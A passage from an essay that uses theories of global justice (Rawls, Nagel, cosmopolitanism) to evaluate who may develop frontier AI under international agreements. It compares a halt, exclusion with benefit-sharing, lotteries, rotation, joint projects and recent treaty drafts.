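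But always putting survival first would require people to stay poor for even the slightest reduction in risk, and no society accepts that. It seems more reasonable to set a ceiling on the risk that anyone may impose and compare prospects only among the arrangements below it. With a ceiling of 3 per cent, only the halt remains. With a ceiling of 10 per cent, both forms of exclusion also remain, and exclusion with sharing is again the best option under the difference principle. The theories of global justice do not determine where the ceiling should be, so people who hold the same theory can disagree about the halt.

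The example also leaves out people not yet born. Suppose survival has an extra value, *F*, for all the lives that would follow. For the poor state, exclusion with sharing is worth 0.95 × (45 + *F*) and the halt 0.98 × (30 + *F*). The halt is better if *F* is more than 445, about ten times what a poor person has under exclusion with sharing. Anyone who expects humanity to last for thousands of years will probably put *F* above that. Others doubt that people who never come to exist have lost anything, and would give *F* a much lower value.

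Even if future people count for a great deal, that alone does not show that today's poor should bear the burden of protecting them. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades, long enough for many people to live and die without the medicines or income that AI could have brought them. A fair halt would therefore also involve transfers to the poor. If the frontier state transferred 15 of its 80 points to the poor state, the poorest would have expected prospects of 44.1, higher than under any arrangement in the table. Larger transfers under exclusion could raise their prospects further still, so the difference principle's verdict depends on how much sharing governments can secure.

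Someone who thinks that no gain in income can justify unequal development rights would reject both forms of exclusion, leaving two options, open development and the halt. Open development gives all three states slightly higher expected prospects, but the risk of catastrophe is ten times lower under the halt. A government that demands equal rights and believes the danger is serious should therefore probably support a ban that applies equally to every state.

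### By lead, by lot, in turn or together

If governments decide that the world can safely have only one or two frontier projects, and that several states could run them well, they need a way to choose among those states.

Letting the present leaders continue is the simplest option. It spreads no dangerous knowledge to new builders, and the leaders are the states that would be hardest to stop. But these reasons would no longer hold if the leaders became careless or others caught up, and Finke puts the American lead over China at only about seven months. Lasting inequality can also undermine an agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan fewer large warships than Britain or the United States, and Japan eventually gave notice that it would leave.

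Cosmopolitans could accept reserving frontier AI development for the current leaders if this did the most for the world's worst-off people. Rawls's representatives, behind their veil of ignorance, would not treat being ahead as a reason for this right, though they might accept the leaders as temporary trustees for everyone. Nagel would object only if the leaders broke an agreement or violated basic rights, for instance by exposing foreigners to unjustified danger.

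A lottery among qualified states would give each of them the same chance, and losing would not insult any of them. Rawls's representatives might choose one for that reason. Nagel would see no duty to hold one, and cosmopolitans would care much more about what the winner shared than about the draw. Cosmopolitans would also want the draw to be safe. If the safest state's project gave everyone a 5 per cent chance of death and the average qualified state's gave them 8 per cent, a lottery would raise everyone's risk by three percentage points. A theory that starts from individual people could hardly accept that increase for the sake of fairness to governments.

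Under rotation, states would take turns holding the privilege of developing frontier AI. This suits a slow technology better than AI, because the first turn might matter more than all the later ones, and another state would learn how to build the systems at every handover. States could avoid spreading that knowledge by keeping the project in one place and rotating who chairs its board or directs its inspections. This would appeal to a Rawlsian, because it treats peoples as equals without increasing the danger. It would not in itself help the poor. Nagel would see it as one more term that states could accept or refuse.

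Joint development would let several states own and supervise a single project. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* notes that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than other ways of controlling AI, but might erode national sovereignty. The most detailed plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation countries set up to run communications satellites together. "AGI" here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

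The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that are essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Ownership, and with it voting power, would be divided as follows:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent.
- The other founding members would hold 15 per cent between them.
- All countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, half of it in equal national portions and half according to population.
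- Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The founders together would hold 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to decide everything without votes from the rest of the world. Indonesia, with about 3.5 per cent of the world's people, would receive about 0.2 per cent of the ownership unless it bought more.

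Other parts of the plan would restrain the United States. Leaders of every founding member could shut down the project's data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could unlock unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Countries outside the project that gave up frontier training would get cheap but restricted access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A Rawlsian would welcome that promise but would want non-members to be able to enforce it.

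Forethought admits that the small group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything. Cosmopolitans could accept this defence if it were true, because the difference principle compares only feasible arrangements. But if fairer terms are infeasible because the US government would refuse them, it cannot use that refusal to justify the share it receives. Nagel would have little objection to the division of votes, since the founders and everyone else would be free to bargain over it.

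### Conditions in recent treaty proposals

World leaders at the United Nations called in September 2026 for governments to rein in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomes their calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, but says the situation is urgent enough to need practical solutions. Treaty drafts have so far given more detail on pacing than on capacity-building.

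Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, propose a halt to frontier AI development. Their draft agreement would forbid every member, including the United States and China, from training a model with more than 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, about as many as a well-funded university laboratory has, would have to move to monitored facilities.

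These limits apply equally to every member, but members would not have equal control over them. Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus and could veto changes to the thresholds. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored training run. A university in Jakarta wanting to train a medium-sized model for Indonesian languages would thus need permission from two foreign governments. The draft defends the small council as quick and realistic, and Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states might join it. A Rawlsian could accept a small emergency committee, but would object that power is a poor criterion for membership when everyone bears the risk.

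The draft also contains little about sharing. Its preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure could encourage states to join, but none of the fifteen articles that MIRI summarises requires members to share income. States that stayed out would be denied the chips, and could face sanctions or, as a last resort, military action if they tried to build superintelligence. This treaty corresponds to the halt without a transfer in the invented example. It would satisfy the argument from harm prevention and Nagel's humanitarian floor, but Rawls would add assistance for burdened societies, and cosmopolitans would ask for more.

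*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that depends more on conduct. Above a threshold of computing power, developers would have to pass audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause a project if the risk was unacceptable. Belfield's certificates work similarly. Both proposals allow new developers in principle, so neither names a permanent upper tier. Their weakness, as the example shows, is that if several certified projects each carry some risk, the total could still be too high.

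*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to exclusion with sharing. It combines redistribution of the economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. A cosmopolitan would want all three. In the example, redistribution raises the poor state from 30 to 45. Technology transfer and capacity-building may conflict with non-proliferation, because people who learn to build ordinary AI systems also learn part of how to build dangerous ones.

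If danger is the reason for a restriction, the restriction should end when the danger does. Otherwise a temporary safety measure becomes a permanent privilege for whoever was allowed to continue developing AI. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their halt, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Forethought describes its arrangement as interim and would replace it within five years of the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

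Finke recommends limiting the agreement to five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. This right would be valuable to China but almost worthless to a poor state, which could not build such a data centre even in four years. The poor state would benefit more from a clause requiring the permitted builders to share their gains while the restrictions lasted.
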